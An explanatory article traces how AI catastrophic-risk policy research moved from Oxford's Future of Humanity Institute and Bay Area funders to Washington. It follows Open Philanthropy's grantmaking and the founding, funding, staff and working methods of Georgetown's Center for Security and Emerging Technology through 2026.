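# The shift of catastrophic-risk AI policy work from Oxford and the Bay Area to Washington

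## Where AI risk policy research was done before 2019

Before 2019, Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area were the main centers of research on how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a global catastrophe and what governments and companies should do to prevent one. The field was small, and at the end of 2018 its best-known policy group, in Oxford, had five full-time researchers. From 2019, some of the field's researchers and funders built institutions in Washington and began to write for American officials.

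In this literature, catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of major institutions. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. If AI helped start a nuclear war that killed a tenth of the world's people, the war would be catastrophic but not existential, provided the survivors could rebuild. AI governance covers the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, along with the study of them. It is usually paired with AI safety, the technical work of making systems do what their builders intend.

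Many people in the field came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Louise Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, traced the movement to Silicon Valley and Oxford in the 2010s, when its causes included global poverty, animal welfare and infectious disease. Part of it later took up longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority. Longtermists reason that the future could hold far more people than are alive today, so even a small cut in the chance of extinction is worth a great deal, and someone who thinks an AI disaster is unlikely may still spend a career trying to prevent it.

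### Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilisation. Anders Sandberg, who worked there, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that FHI initially had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They felt obliged to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic, sometimes on topics they thought less important, because that paid the bills. Up to 2016, about 60 percent of the money came from the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary body within the university, and the rest came equally from the reinsurance company Amlin and from private donors.

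Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), on machines far more capable than people, changed the institute's finances. Open Philanthropy, a Californian foundation, became its most important funder. It gave £1.6 million in 2017 and made a much larger award in 2018, which drew on what was then the biggest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The grant page, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, lists a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years for the 2018 award, with part of it conditional on hiring. Not all of the money was for AI, and large shares went to biosecurity and a training programme for young researchers.

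The AI governance work began in earnest in 2017, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to run a programme soon named the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Its characteristic product was a research agenda. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) asked readers to imagine a leading lab concluding, a year from then, that one big push could give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or military strategy. Nobody would know which abilities would arrive first or how hard it would be to build the systems safely. The field's job was to have useful advice ready for labs and governments by that point.

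Dafoe named four sources of catastrophe. Lie detection, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons could make a dictatorship very hard to dislodge. AI could make preventive war more tempting to a great power, or speed up a crisis until no human could manage it. Superhuman systems could pursue goals at odds with human values and wipe people out. Competition could gradually lead everyone to give up what they cared about in order to keep up. Only the superhuman systems resemble the rogue machine of popular accounts, while war and dictatorship already concerned foreign and defence ministries.

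He sorted the research into three clusters and compared them to parts of building a city. Work on the "technical landscape", meaning what AI will be able to do, when, and how safely, is like finding out the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" covers the conflicts among firms, states and publics, which are like the quarrels among a city's developers, residents and businesses. "Ideal governance" is like the master plan they might agree on if they could.

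Dafoe said he wrote his research agenda for "a community of scholars, policymakers, and philanthropists who prioritize addressing extreme stakes", many of them effective altruists. He warned that it was long and dense, that newcomers might need several months to get up to speed, and that he had deliberately not said which questions should come first. A congressional aide with only days to prepare for a hearing could do very little with it. That is not a fault in a research agenda, but Dafoe himself observed that leaders of governments and firms were already asking for guidance while scholars paid the subject almost no attention.

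GovAI measured its year much as other academic centres do. Its annual report for 2018 lists more than ten research outputs and six staff talks at effective altruism conferences, but no law, regulation or official decision among the results. It also records that over 50 news outlets had covered GovAI's report on malicious uses of AI, and that a survey of machine-learning researchers had ranked 16th among the most discussed articles of 2017 on Altmetric, a service that counts mentions of research.

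Oxford's researchers did talk to governments. Sandberg names eight whom the British parliament invited to present over the years. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in 2015, and Dafoe appeared before a subcommittee of the European Parliament in 2018. They had less contact with Washington, and most of what GovAI's report describes concerned China. Jeffrey Ding, who had written a study of Chinese AI strategy, was invited to lecture to Washington policy people at Georgetown University, and he and two colleagues argued in *Foreign Affairs* against treating AI as an arms race.

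### The Bay Area

Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, made the case for spending on AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He saw at least a 10 percent chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, but he thought the stakes were high enough, and the other funders few enough, to justify the spending. He also wanted more institutions with policy expertise to work through what governments should do, but he feared that publicity about the risks would lead to premature or counterproductive regulation. That fear helps explain why the foundation did not begin with a campaign in Washington.

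The foundation measured its success by the growth of the field. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer in charge, explained why in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). Nobody can rerun history to see which grant improved the long-run future, but a funder can at least track whether more and better people are working on the problem. He knew to look for technical safety researchers among machine-learning professors and their doctoral students, but admitted that for policy and strategy the foundation was "not really sure how to build this field", since no academic discipline already held people with the right mix of skills. The foundation was funding FHI, talking to think tanks and government groups, and making small experimental grants.

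The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, was the furthest from any policy audience. Its mathematicians and programmers worked on the theory of how an artificial agent could reason and make decisions reliably. The staff called their goal "deconfusion", being able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), 637 contributors gave just over $5.1 million that year, including $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.02 million from an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) announced that most new results would stay internal unless the staff saw a specific reason to release them, partly for fear that insights about safety would also help people build more powerful systems. It also said that MIRI was not trying to gain influence, persuade people or build a field.

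Funders have trouble judging research of that kind, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, and the deciding factor was one respected machine-learning researcher's very positive review of a single mathematical result. Open Philanthropy wrote on the grant page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, that it was still sceptical of the research as a whole but funded it for a "nontrivial chance" that it would prove extremely valuable.

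The AI labs had far more money and a different audience. They published for other machine-learning researchers, mostly at conferences, and they succeeded when their systems did something new. OpenAI, founded in 2015 as a non-profit, was in San Francisco, and its main rival, Google's DeepMind, was in London. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy pledged OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined its board. Open Philanthropy (2017) argued that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. The foundation was betting that the people worth persuading ran labs, and most of them lived nearby. It planned to judge the grant partly by whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. It also disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers who advised the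 foundation, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and that he was about to become Amodei's brother-in-law.

### How officials in Washington get advice

Few of the 535 voting members of Congress have time to read research, so their aides read or skim it. An aide in a member's personal office usually covers several subjects and has to turn what outsiders tell her into a question, an amendment or a line in a speech. Outsiders usually brief her through a half-hour meeting and a page or two of text.

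Congressional committees do much of the detailed work on bills. Each has its own staff and covers an area such as armed services, commerce or science. The chair decides what to hold hearings on, and the majority party's staff choose most of the witnesses. A witness submits written testimony beforehand, speaks for about five minutes and takes questions. Staff tend to invite people they already know or have heard of, so it helps to live in Washington. Congress has its own researchers at the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office. But in 1995 it shut the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology, and outside experts have filled part of the gap.

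Agencies write the rules that put a law into effect. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, gives the public a month or two to comment in writing, and must respond to the significant comments when it issues the final rule. It may first publish a request for comment, a list of open questions that anyone may answer, but it doesn't have to reply to the answers. Presidents, however, sign executive orders without a comment period, and export controls are exempt from most of the act's requirements, so knowing the officials matters more in those areas.

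Think tanks depend on these arrangements. They publish short reports, brief staff in private, supply witnesses, and employ former officials who may well return to government when their party wins.

Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, opened a 2020 post with an example of foundation-funded research that led to legislation. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and his co-authors wrote a report on the Soviet arsenal and, shortly before publication, presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged. Later that year the senators introduced a bill that Carter had helped draft. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads.

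Muehlhauser picked the case as an inspiration, and one famous success does not show how often such reports have any effect. Carter also knew what to ask for, an advantage the AI funders lacked. Muehlhauser wrote that he could not say whether tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe would lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it by favouring development in countries with weaker safety standards.

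### What moved and what stayed

The shift to Washington began with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in January 2019. Other new institutions followed. People from research groups and foundations joined these institutions or took government posts, and they wrote for congressional aides and agency officials rather than for one another.

The field as a whole did not move to Washington. Open Philanthropy kept its office in San Francisco and continued to fund work in Oxford, the Bay Area and Washington. In 2025, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Alexander Berger and Oehlsen, still listed both technical safety research and national policy work among the funder's main lines of grantmaking, and the technical research included a $40 million call for proposals. MIRI and OpenAI stayed in the Bay Area. GovAI left Oxford University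 in 2021 to avoid its administrative rules and became an independent centre, and FHI closed in 2024 for reasons internal to the university.

- July 2018: Open Philanthropy awards FHI up to £13.4 million over three years.
- August 2018: Dafoe publishes version 1.0 of his AI governance research agenda.
- November 2018: MIRI announces that it will keep most of its new results private.
- January 2019: CSET opens at Georgetown University.
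- 2020: Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy freezes hiring and fundraising at FHI.
- 2021: GovAI leaves Oxford University and becomes independent.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and police arrest Sam Bankman-Fried, a leading donor to effective altruism, on fraud charges.
- 2023: Several new AI policy groups start up in Washington, and the Center for AI Safety registers its first federal lobbyist, as Matsakis reported that October.
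- April 2024: FHI closes.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy changes its name to Coefficient Giving.
- Late 2026: AI risk is an openly partisan subject in the capital.

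## The argument for working in Washington

The case for moving to Washington rests on four premises. Decisions by the American government will strongly affect how advanced AI turns out. Officials lack technical advice and want it. Credibility takes years to earn, so people have to arrive before the decisive period. And officials who understand AI better will make a catastrophe less likely.

Most of this reasoning appears in two essays by Muehlhauser and in *Working in US AI policy* (2019), a guide from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to effective altruists. Open Philanthropy employed Muehlhauser and was 80,000 Hours' largest funder. It was also paying for new jobs in Washington by funding CSET, which it hoped would give governments better-informed advice.

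### The Nunn-Lugar Act as a model

The model was the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which Muehlhauser discussed at the start of his 2020 post, *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*. The Soviet Union then had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over 600 metric tons of fissile material, and thousands of weapons experts went unpaid for months at a time. A state or terrorist group that wanted a bomb could hope to buy one or hire people who knew how to build one.

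The act committed $400 million of American public money to securing and dismantling the weapons, according to *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy*, a history of the people behind the programme. American contractors removed warheads from missiles and moved them to guarded sites in Russia, and specialists from the American nuclear laboratories improved security there. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they had inherited. *Nunn-Lugar Act*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the programme wasteful and a dangerous illusion.

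The foundations that paid for Ash Carter's report on the Soviet arsenal deserve some of the credit for the Nunn-Lugar Act, but how much is unclear. Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a study on Open Philanthropy's own website, found something close to an experiment. A few weeks before the act passed, Senator Nunn and Les Aspin, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had tried to pass a similar measure. It looked like aid to the Soviet Union, the White House did not back it, and they had to withdraw it. Then Carter briefed a group of senators, several changed sides, and the new bill passed the Senate 86 to 8.

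Other things had changed besides the briefing. Nunn now had a Republican partner instead of a fellow Democrat, and Soviet officials had come to Washington to ask for help. Soskis concluded that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the report, though almost certainly not as fast. Speed may have mattered a great deal, because the Soviet Union was weeks from collapse.

### How much the American government matters

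80,000 Hours argued mainly from the federal government's size and powers. The government can tax, regulate, bring antitrust cases and make companies fill its orders first, and its armed forces were already looking to AI to keep their technological lead. To show that one person could matter in so large an organisation, the 80,000 Hours guide divided the discretionary federal budget by the number of officials at each level. In the 2023 revision, this came to about $700,000 a year for the average federal employee and $425 million for each political appointee. The guide warned that this method counts the same dollars several times, since an appointee and all her subordinates can't each control them. It added that some of the most important steps on AI, such as negotiating an agreement between countries, would cost the government very little.

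The argument rested on guesses that at least 20 senior offices would have a say over advanced AI and that about one entrant in ten would reach a senior post, so perhaps 200 people should try. The typical entrant was expected to have little effect, and the case depended on the few who would hold the right post at the right moment. The bet is sensible for a movement with 200 people to place, but harder to justify for any one of them.

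The same guide advised anyone with an offer from a leading AI lab to prefer it to an equally senior policy job in Washington. The labs were closer to the technology and had fewer senior people, and someone who had worked at one could probably move into government later. Muehlhauser also expected technology and security policymakers in the United States, China and a few other places to share the decisive choices with the technology firms that had the most computing power, and perhaps with a few chip companies. This evidence supported sending some people to Washington while keeping others in the Bay Area.

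Later events confirmed the claim that the government would matter. From 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Berger and Oehlsen observed in 2025 that governments, especially those of the United States and China, began to prioritize AI competitiveness and access to semiconductors after the release of ChatGPT.

### What officials wanted to know

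Most of the evidence that officials wanted advice came from asking them. 80,000 Hours based its guide on conversations with three senior government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers and several outside advisers and researchers. Senior people in government said they struggled to find qualified staff, and speakers complained of the same shortage at every national-security and technology conference that 80,000 Hours attended.

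This is good evidence of vacancies but weaker evidence that officials would listen to warnings about catastrophe. The guide acknowledged that much of the demand was probably for machine-learning engineers.

Helen Toner advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy before helping to found CSET. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' podcast, Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, she described her recent testimony to a commission that Congress created to look for risks in America's dealings with China. The commissioners had sent questions in advance, and these fitted CSET's work so well that she took her answers from colleagues' draft reports. Several of the questions would have been easy to garble, but the commissioners or their staff had got them right.

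So the demand was real, but the commission had chosen the subject, which was China. Toner used the hearing to correct officials' tendency to think of AI as they would a rocket or an aircraft, "a widget that they need to lock safely within the US's borders". She told them that AI was a very general set of methods, that researchers published most of their advances openly, and that policies based on the wrong picture would be mistaken. Her testimony is a fair example of what an outside expert can do in a hearing.

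Official interest kept growing. By July 2023, 80,000 Hours had seen activity on AI in dozens of agencies, offices and congressional committees. The premise that officials wanted technical advice has held up well, but there is little evidence in the 2019 interviews of whether they wanted advice on human extinction.

### Arriving early

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) described a possible "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years in which people might make the decisions that most affect how transformative AI turns out. If one comes before 2100, he thought it most likely to begin between 2025 and 2060 and to last 2 to 15 years. He did not argue for these dates and allowed that many of the important decisions might come earlier. One option he recommended was to spend years earning credibility, "both deserved and perceived", while studying the problem, and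 to use it once it was clearer what to ask for.

In 2017, Carrick Flynn, then manager of FHI's AI strategy programme, had already urged effective altruists to get into influential positions, especially in the federal government, and be ready to mobilise at short notice. His post, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, now carries a label saying that he no longer endorses it.

The history of the Nunn-Lugar Act supports the advice to prepare. David Hamburg became president of the Carnegie Corporation in 1982 and hired Jane Wales, an arms-control expert. For nine years they paid for research and brought American and Soviet scientists together with politicians. Nunn and Lugar sat with Hamburg on a committee about the spread of weapons. When a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed in August 1991 and the Soviet Union began to collapse, these people already knew one another and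 had been working on the problem for years. The bill became law that December, and a group that had first met in August would hardly have had time to prepare.

But Hamburg's network had built its reputation on nuclear weapons and then gave advice on the same subject. A young effective altruist who joined the Defense Department in 2019 might spend a decade on procurement, hoping that people would later trust her on AI. 80,000 Hours admitted that officials on the way to senior posts spend most of their time on other matters and that some of their skills do not transfer. An appointee of one party may also be unable to work in the other party's administration.

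The guide replied that someone who has learned how policy gets made can use the knowledge on any subject. It also cited secondhand accounts of staff with a scientific background who ended up in charge of important issues outside their field, simply because colleagues assumed they knew the most about anything technical. This explains how a trusted generalist comes to handle AI, but it doesn't show that her superiors will believe her when she gives them unwelcome news about it.

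ChatGPT appeared the year after Muehlhauser's second essay, and in June 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, launched a framework for AI legislation. By then, anyone who had reached Washington in 2019 had had four years to become known, while a reader who set out on Muehlhauser's advice in 2021 had had two. Early arrivals did have an advantage, as Muehlhauser had expected, but "many years of dedicated service" was a slow plan given how quickly Congress took up AI. Even so, 80,000 Hours, in *The US AI policy landscape* (2025), still found it hard to predict when and where the key decisions would be made, and advised readers to build up skills and connections.

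In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a forum post under his username, Muehlhauser later credited most of the concrete progress on worst-case risks to dozens of people who had worked patiently for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included the export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes. He had led the grantmaking behind some of that work, so he is not a neutral judge. In the same post he called a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and trusted advisers had evidently been unable to create that will.

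### Advising without agreed goals

The premise that better-informed officials lower the risk is the hardest to defend, because an adviser needs some idea of which decisions would be better. People in the field talk about "intermediate goals", such as tighter regulation of AI, which are more specific than reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe but broader than any single intervention. In 2021, after hundreds of hours discussing such goals with other veterans, Muehlhauser reported "very little consensus" on which would do more good than harm. The veterans did not even agree on whether faster or slower progress in AI would be safer, and he thought there might be less agreement than a few years before.

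A footnote to his 2020 essay on Open Philanthropy's site shows how this uncertainty raises a funder's costs. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If it also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm. A funder can therefore tolerate far fewer grants that backfire than grants that achieve nothing.

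In 2017, Flynn had drawn the stricter conclusion that nobody should propose AI policy yet, apart from a few safe recommendations. He did not know whether the United States should want a national AI laboratory, or strict liability for accidents, which makes whoever causes the harm pay even if they were not negligent. A wrong policy would be hard to reverse, since it is "much easier to start an arms race than to stop it" and Congress seldom passes the exact opposite of a law it has just adopted.

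Defenders of the move had several replies. In its career profile *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, 80,000 Hours told newcomers to spend their first few years learning how government works and meeting people, not pushing a particular proposal. Open Philanthropy looked for the few goals that seemed good on most views, such as better methods for checking that an AI system is safe. Federal employees had told 80,000 Hours that they did good more often by stopping harmful policies than by starting useful ones, and a bad policy can be easier to recognise than the best one. Toner thought it could be enough to bring a slightly different concern to the discussion. Her example, a grand one by her own account, was Robert Kennedy. According to one biographer, he influenced the Cuban missile crisis because he thought more about civilians than the others present did.

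These replies justify a modest kind of advice, and Toner's testimony shows that such advice can be useful. The difficulty remains that an official who learns that a handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips can use that fact either to slow AI down or to win a race. But silence has a drawback too, because a congressional aide who wants to know what to do about a bill will get advice from someone else if a careful adviser declines to give it.

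The most serious objection was the fear of a race. 80,000 Hours also raised it, warning that some kinds of government involvement could lead developers to cut corners on safety. An official who becomes convinced that AI will decide the balance of power may well conclude that his country should develop it first. Competition between the United States and China did intensify. A few dozen researchers probably do not deserve most of the blame, since the commercial success of chatbots would have drawn both governments in without them. But the outcome counts against the idea that official attention makes AI safer.

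Open Philanthropy kept looking for goals it could back. In late 2022 Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, asked 229 knowledgeable people about 53 possible goals and received 107 responses. The following April Muehlhauser wrote in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* that much had changed, and published his own list. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced it in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). His first idea was to control exports of the most capable general models, such as any trained with as much computing power as $1 billion could then buy. His second was to require security features on the most advanced chips. He believed that the United States generally regulates too much, but he made an exception for a technology that half of its own experts thought had a reasonable chance of ending extremely badly.

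Yet these were one man's tentative opinions. Berger and Oehlsen still described substantial disagreement among experts in 2025, and said that they deliberately funded people who disagreed with them and with one another. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) proposed that the government avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building its capacity to act. This is close to the advice Muehlhauser had given individuals five years earlier. Like that advice, it does not say what officials should do with the capacity once they have it.

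## The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

CSET, at Georgetown University, was the first of the new institutions in Washington. Its staff study how AI and other new technologies affect national security, and they write mainly for American officials. It launched in January 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had never made a larger grant, and this one was about three times what it had promised the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford six months earlier.

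The idea of CSET struck some people as too big. In *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), an interview for ChinaTalk, a podcast on China and technology, Toner recalled that people who heard about "a whole organization" for emerging technology and national security asked whether she meant about four people. CSET had around 30 people by July 2019.

### The founders and the university

The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, and he sat on a commission on AI and national security that Congress had created in 2018. He had also worked in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a non-profit that supports research on growing meat from cells. He was one of the few people trusted by both Open Philanthropy and people in national security. The foundation wrote in *Georgetown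 University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good, and that people in defence and intelligence whom it had consulted respected him.

Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, has a theory that CSET exists only because of Matheny. He thinks the funders had not seen China's progress in AI as a security problem and needed someone they already trusted to persuade them. In 2019, however, Toner had told Wiblin and Harris that the most important cause was demand in Washington for information about AI, though Matheny's arrival and Georgetown's support had also been important.

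Most of the founding team came from government. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source branch, which works from public material. Dewey Murdick, who ran the data team, had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had served on the National Security Council staff before becoming a military appeals judge. Open Philanthropy profiled seven people besides Matheny, and only Toner had come from AI risk work. She had spent nine months in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate between leaving the foundation and joining CSET.

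Georgetown University reported that it was chosen to host the center over several other leading universities because of its place in Washington's policy community and its commitment to ethics. Toner gave similar reasons. Georgetown had security specialists, connections to decision-makers and a name that officials respected, and Joel Hellman, the dean of its School of Foreign Service, was keen to have the center. Matheny also mentioned the alumni, many of whom worked in policy. Hellman's support was valuable because a university can restrict a center it hosts. The following year, FHI's hosts at Oxford froze its hiring and fundraising.

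Open Philanthropy expected the government to act on AI increasingly often, in ways that nobody could predict in detail, and it wanted officials to have good advice when they did. It particularly worried that security officials tended to confuse being ahead in technology with being safe, a concern it took from *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. A country racing for the lead may have more accidents, or help start an arms race that nobody intended. The foundation hoped CSET would make officials take those dangers seriously.

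### The money

Open Philanthropy gave the center another $8 million in January 2021, and in August it added $38.92 million over three years. Together with the original $55 million, these grants total $101.92 million.

Other accounts give different figures. CSET described the August grant as an increase of $42 million, and the student newspaper, The Hoya, gave the same figure in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*. *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a wiki entry on the effective altruists' EA Forum, puts the increase at more than $50 million, perhaps because its editors counted both 2021 grants. These differences are small relative to the total, which every account puts at roughly $100 million or more.

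Both of the 2021 grants were for general support, so CSET could decide how to spend them. Many think tanks rely on funding for one commissioned project after another. Murdick, by then the director, said that CSET's researchers could choose the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables.

### How the staff worked

Toner described CSET's working method to Wiblin and Harris when the center was six months old. The staff started with officials' questions. Many officials wanted to know how the United States compared with China in AI expertise, so the staff made this a project of several months, gathering figures on where students and researchers lived, how they moved between countries and how immigration rules affected them.

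One researcher then looked for specific rule changes, such as changes to visa conditions or to the route from student status to permanent residence. The project focused on changes that agencies could make by themselves. An immigration specialist had told Toner that any bill on the subject would "snowball" into comprehensive reform, which nobody in Congress wanted to handle. Toner hoped that an official could take three proposals from a CSET paper and carry them out. She thought officials had the power to act but no time to work out the options.

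The center had a team of analysts, who led the research projects, and a team of data scientists, who found and prepared published papers, investment records, job advertisements and résumés. They were betting that the intelligence agencies had overlooked much of this material because it was openly available. Two outside fellows who worked at leading AI labs checked the analysts' work for technical mistakes.

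Because CSET uses open sources, officials can also send one another links to its papers. They often can't share internal reports, since so many are classified. Toner told ChinaTalk that this had been a "game-changer" for the center's work with the Defense Department. In 2025 CSET published an analysis of nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts from the Chinese military. The largest went to state-owned companies, but most went to private firms and universities. The staff used language models to help read the documents, which would have taken far longer in 2019.

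Each long project was supposed to produce a full report and something shorter, such as a newspaper article. A new report gave the staff an excuse to ask officials for a meeting. Between long projects, they answered narrower questions from particular agencies as fast as they could. According to CSET (2023), they gave more than 300 briefings that year and testified eight times. Those figures reflect the staff's access to officials but not what officials did with the advice.

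The center's other main goal was to train people for government. Toner said that very few people understood machine learning and could also discuss it with an undersecretary of defense in terms of his daily concerns. CSET therefore hired researchers early in their careers, hoping they would move on to government posts. By August 2021, former CSET staff were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress.

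When Wiblin asked Toner for a past success to imitate, she chose the RAND Corporation, the think tank whose analysts worked out much of the theory of nuclear deterrence early in the Cold War. RAND's strategists are famous for new ideas, but Toner said in the same interview that she did not expect most of CSET's value to come from ideas that nobody had thought of before.

Taking research topics from officials also biased CSET's work toward what already worried them, which in 2019 was competition with China. Wiblin asked whether CSET thought about future systems that could reason generally and learn new tasks as people do. Toner replied that this was interesting to read about at weekends but "not really something that's in our wheelhouse", because CSET wanted to be useful for near-term decisions.

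### What the funder feared

Open Philanthropy published both its reasons for making the grant and its doubts about it. One doubt was that the grant might be premature, because the risks and benefits of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood. CSET's staff avoided this problem by advising on questions they could study without a theory of superhuman AI, such as how visa rules affect graduate students.

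In a 2025 interview published by CSET, Toner said that analysts once had to choose between concrete questions about fairly basic systems and abstract speculation about advanced ones, but that they could now often do concrete work on advanced systems because some already existed. Her account largely confirms the foundation's doubt. In its early years, CSET had plenty of useful advice to give, but much less about the kind of AI that had led the foundation to fund it.

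The foundation also feared that CSET would draw attention to AI as a security matter and prompt heavy government involvement, especially regulation, too early. It trusted the staff to be careful, and at first they were. Toner argued against restrictions on publishing AI research, which she thought would drive good researchers abroad. CSET advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to develop a national facility for testing AI products and write standards for safety and reliability. Neither proposal would have put binding rules on AI developers.

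Congress passed no general law on AI safety in CSET's first five years. The government instead imposed export controls and subsidized chip factories, and CSET claims to have laid part of the groundwork for the subsidies. In 2023 Muehlhauser, who had investigated the original grant for Open Philanthropy, published tentative ideas for regulating AI. In 2025 three CSET researchers argued in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, against a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Neither he nor the three researchers still thought that all regulation would be premature, so the fear of premature regulation mattered less than it had in 2019.

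The foundation considered Matheny's leadership a large part of the case for the grant and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left after about two years. In 2021 he took senior White House posts on technology and national security, and in 2022 he became president of RAND.

Murdick succeeded him, and the foundation renewed its funding in August 2021 with a grant that averaged about $13 million a year, up from $11 million a year for the first. Murdick told The Hoya that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one was "validation". His account has some support, since the foundation had given itself an explicit reason to stop and chose to pay more, though a director would naturally describe a renewal that way.

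Matheny's departure was partly a loss for CSET, but it also put its director in a key policy role, and Open Philanthropy had listed training people for such roles among the goals of its funding. Toner later cited RAND's large programme on emerging technology as a sign that other think tanks had taken up CSET's model, and said the programme now gave CSET some competition.

### Size, funders and plans in 2026

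Murdick ran the center for nearly five years, according to CSET (2025). Toner, who had also served on OpenAI's board, became interim executive director on September 2, 2025, and was executive director by the following summer. The center had shrunk by then, from 63 full-time staff in 2023 to 49 staff listed on CSET's *Our Team* in July 2026, plus seven non-resident or affiliated scholars. About a dozen of the 49 worked on data, software or surveys.

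CSET's sources of funding had changed more than its size. Murdick had announced in 2023 that CSET would diversify its funding. CSET's *Funding Policy* groups donors by their total giving over the years, and Open Philanthropy is still the only one in the top bracket, above $10 million. But the list of 2025 donors includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving, its new name. CSET (2026) gives no reason. The omission does not prove that the funder had ended its relationship with CSET, because a multi-year grant can keep paying salaries long after it is made.

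The largest donors in 2025 were Google's charitable arm and Craig Falls, an individual, who each gave $1 million or more. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation each gave at least $100,000. Nvidia, which sells the chips that American export controls cover, gave less than $15,000. Danzig, whose argument had helped justify the first grant, was also a small donor.

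These gifts are much smaller than the ones CSET started with, and staff have to seek them. CSET's September 2026 job notice, *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, includes contributing to funding proposals and meeting current and prospective funders among the duties. The head of a research team therefore has less of the freedom that Murdick praised in 2021.

Toner used the change of leadership to review the center's strategy and chose four priorities for 2026. CSET would do more work on the American and Chinese technology industries and continue its research on how the United States can use AI responsibly for national security. It would invest in Project ATLAS, which uses language models to sort the world's scientific papers so that officials can see which fields are emerging. It would also expand its work on the security and governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable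 systems.

CSET had already held a private workshop in July 2025 on the automation of AI research, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The experts there disagreed strongly about how far this would go, and CSET staff wrote up where the experts agreed, where they really differed and what data might settle the matter. In Toner's view, AI insiders talked about the subject constantly and policymakers hardly at all. CSET was now bringing officials a topic they had not asked for, whereas in 2019 it had mostly let them choose.

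### Was it a catastrophic-risk organisation?

Effective altruists often treated CSET as a catastrophic-risk organization. Open Philanthropy funded it from its budget for the risks of advanced AI. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made it one of four recommendations in a report on safeguarding the long-term future, according to the EA Forum.

Toner told ChinaTalk in 2025 that she came from the AI safety community, but that most of her team at CSET was not "AGI-pilled". The term describes people who believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, is coming soon and will change everything. She said CSET had studied how AI systems improve as they grow and how to test them for dangerous behaviour, but had not done what she jokingly called "OMG AGI" work.

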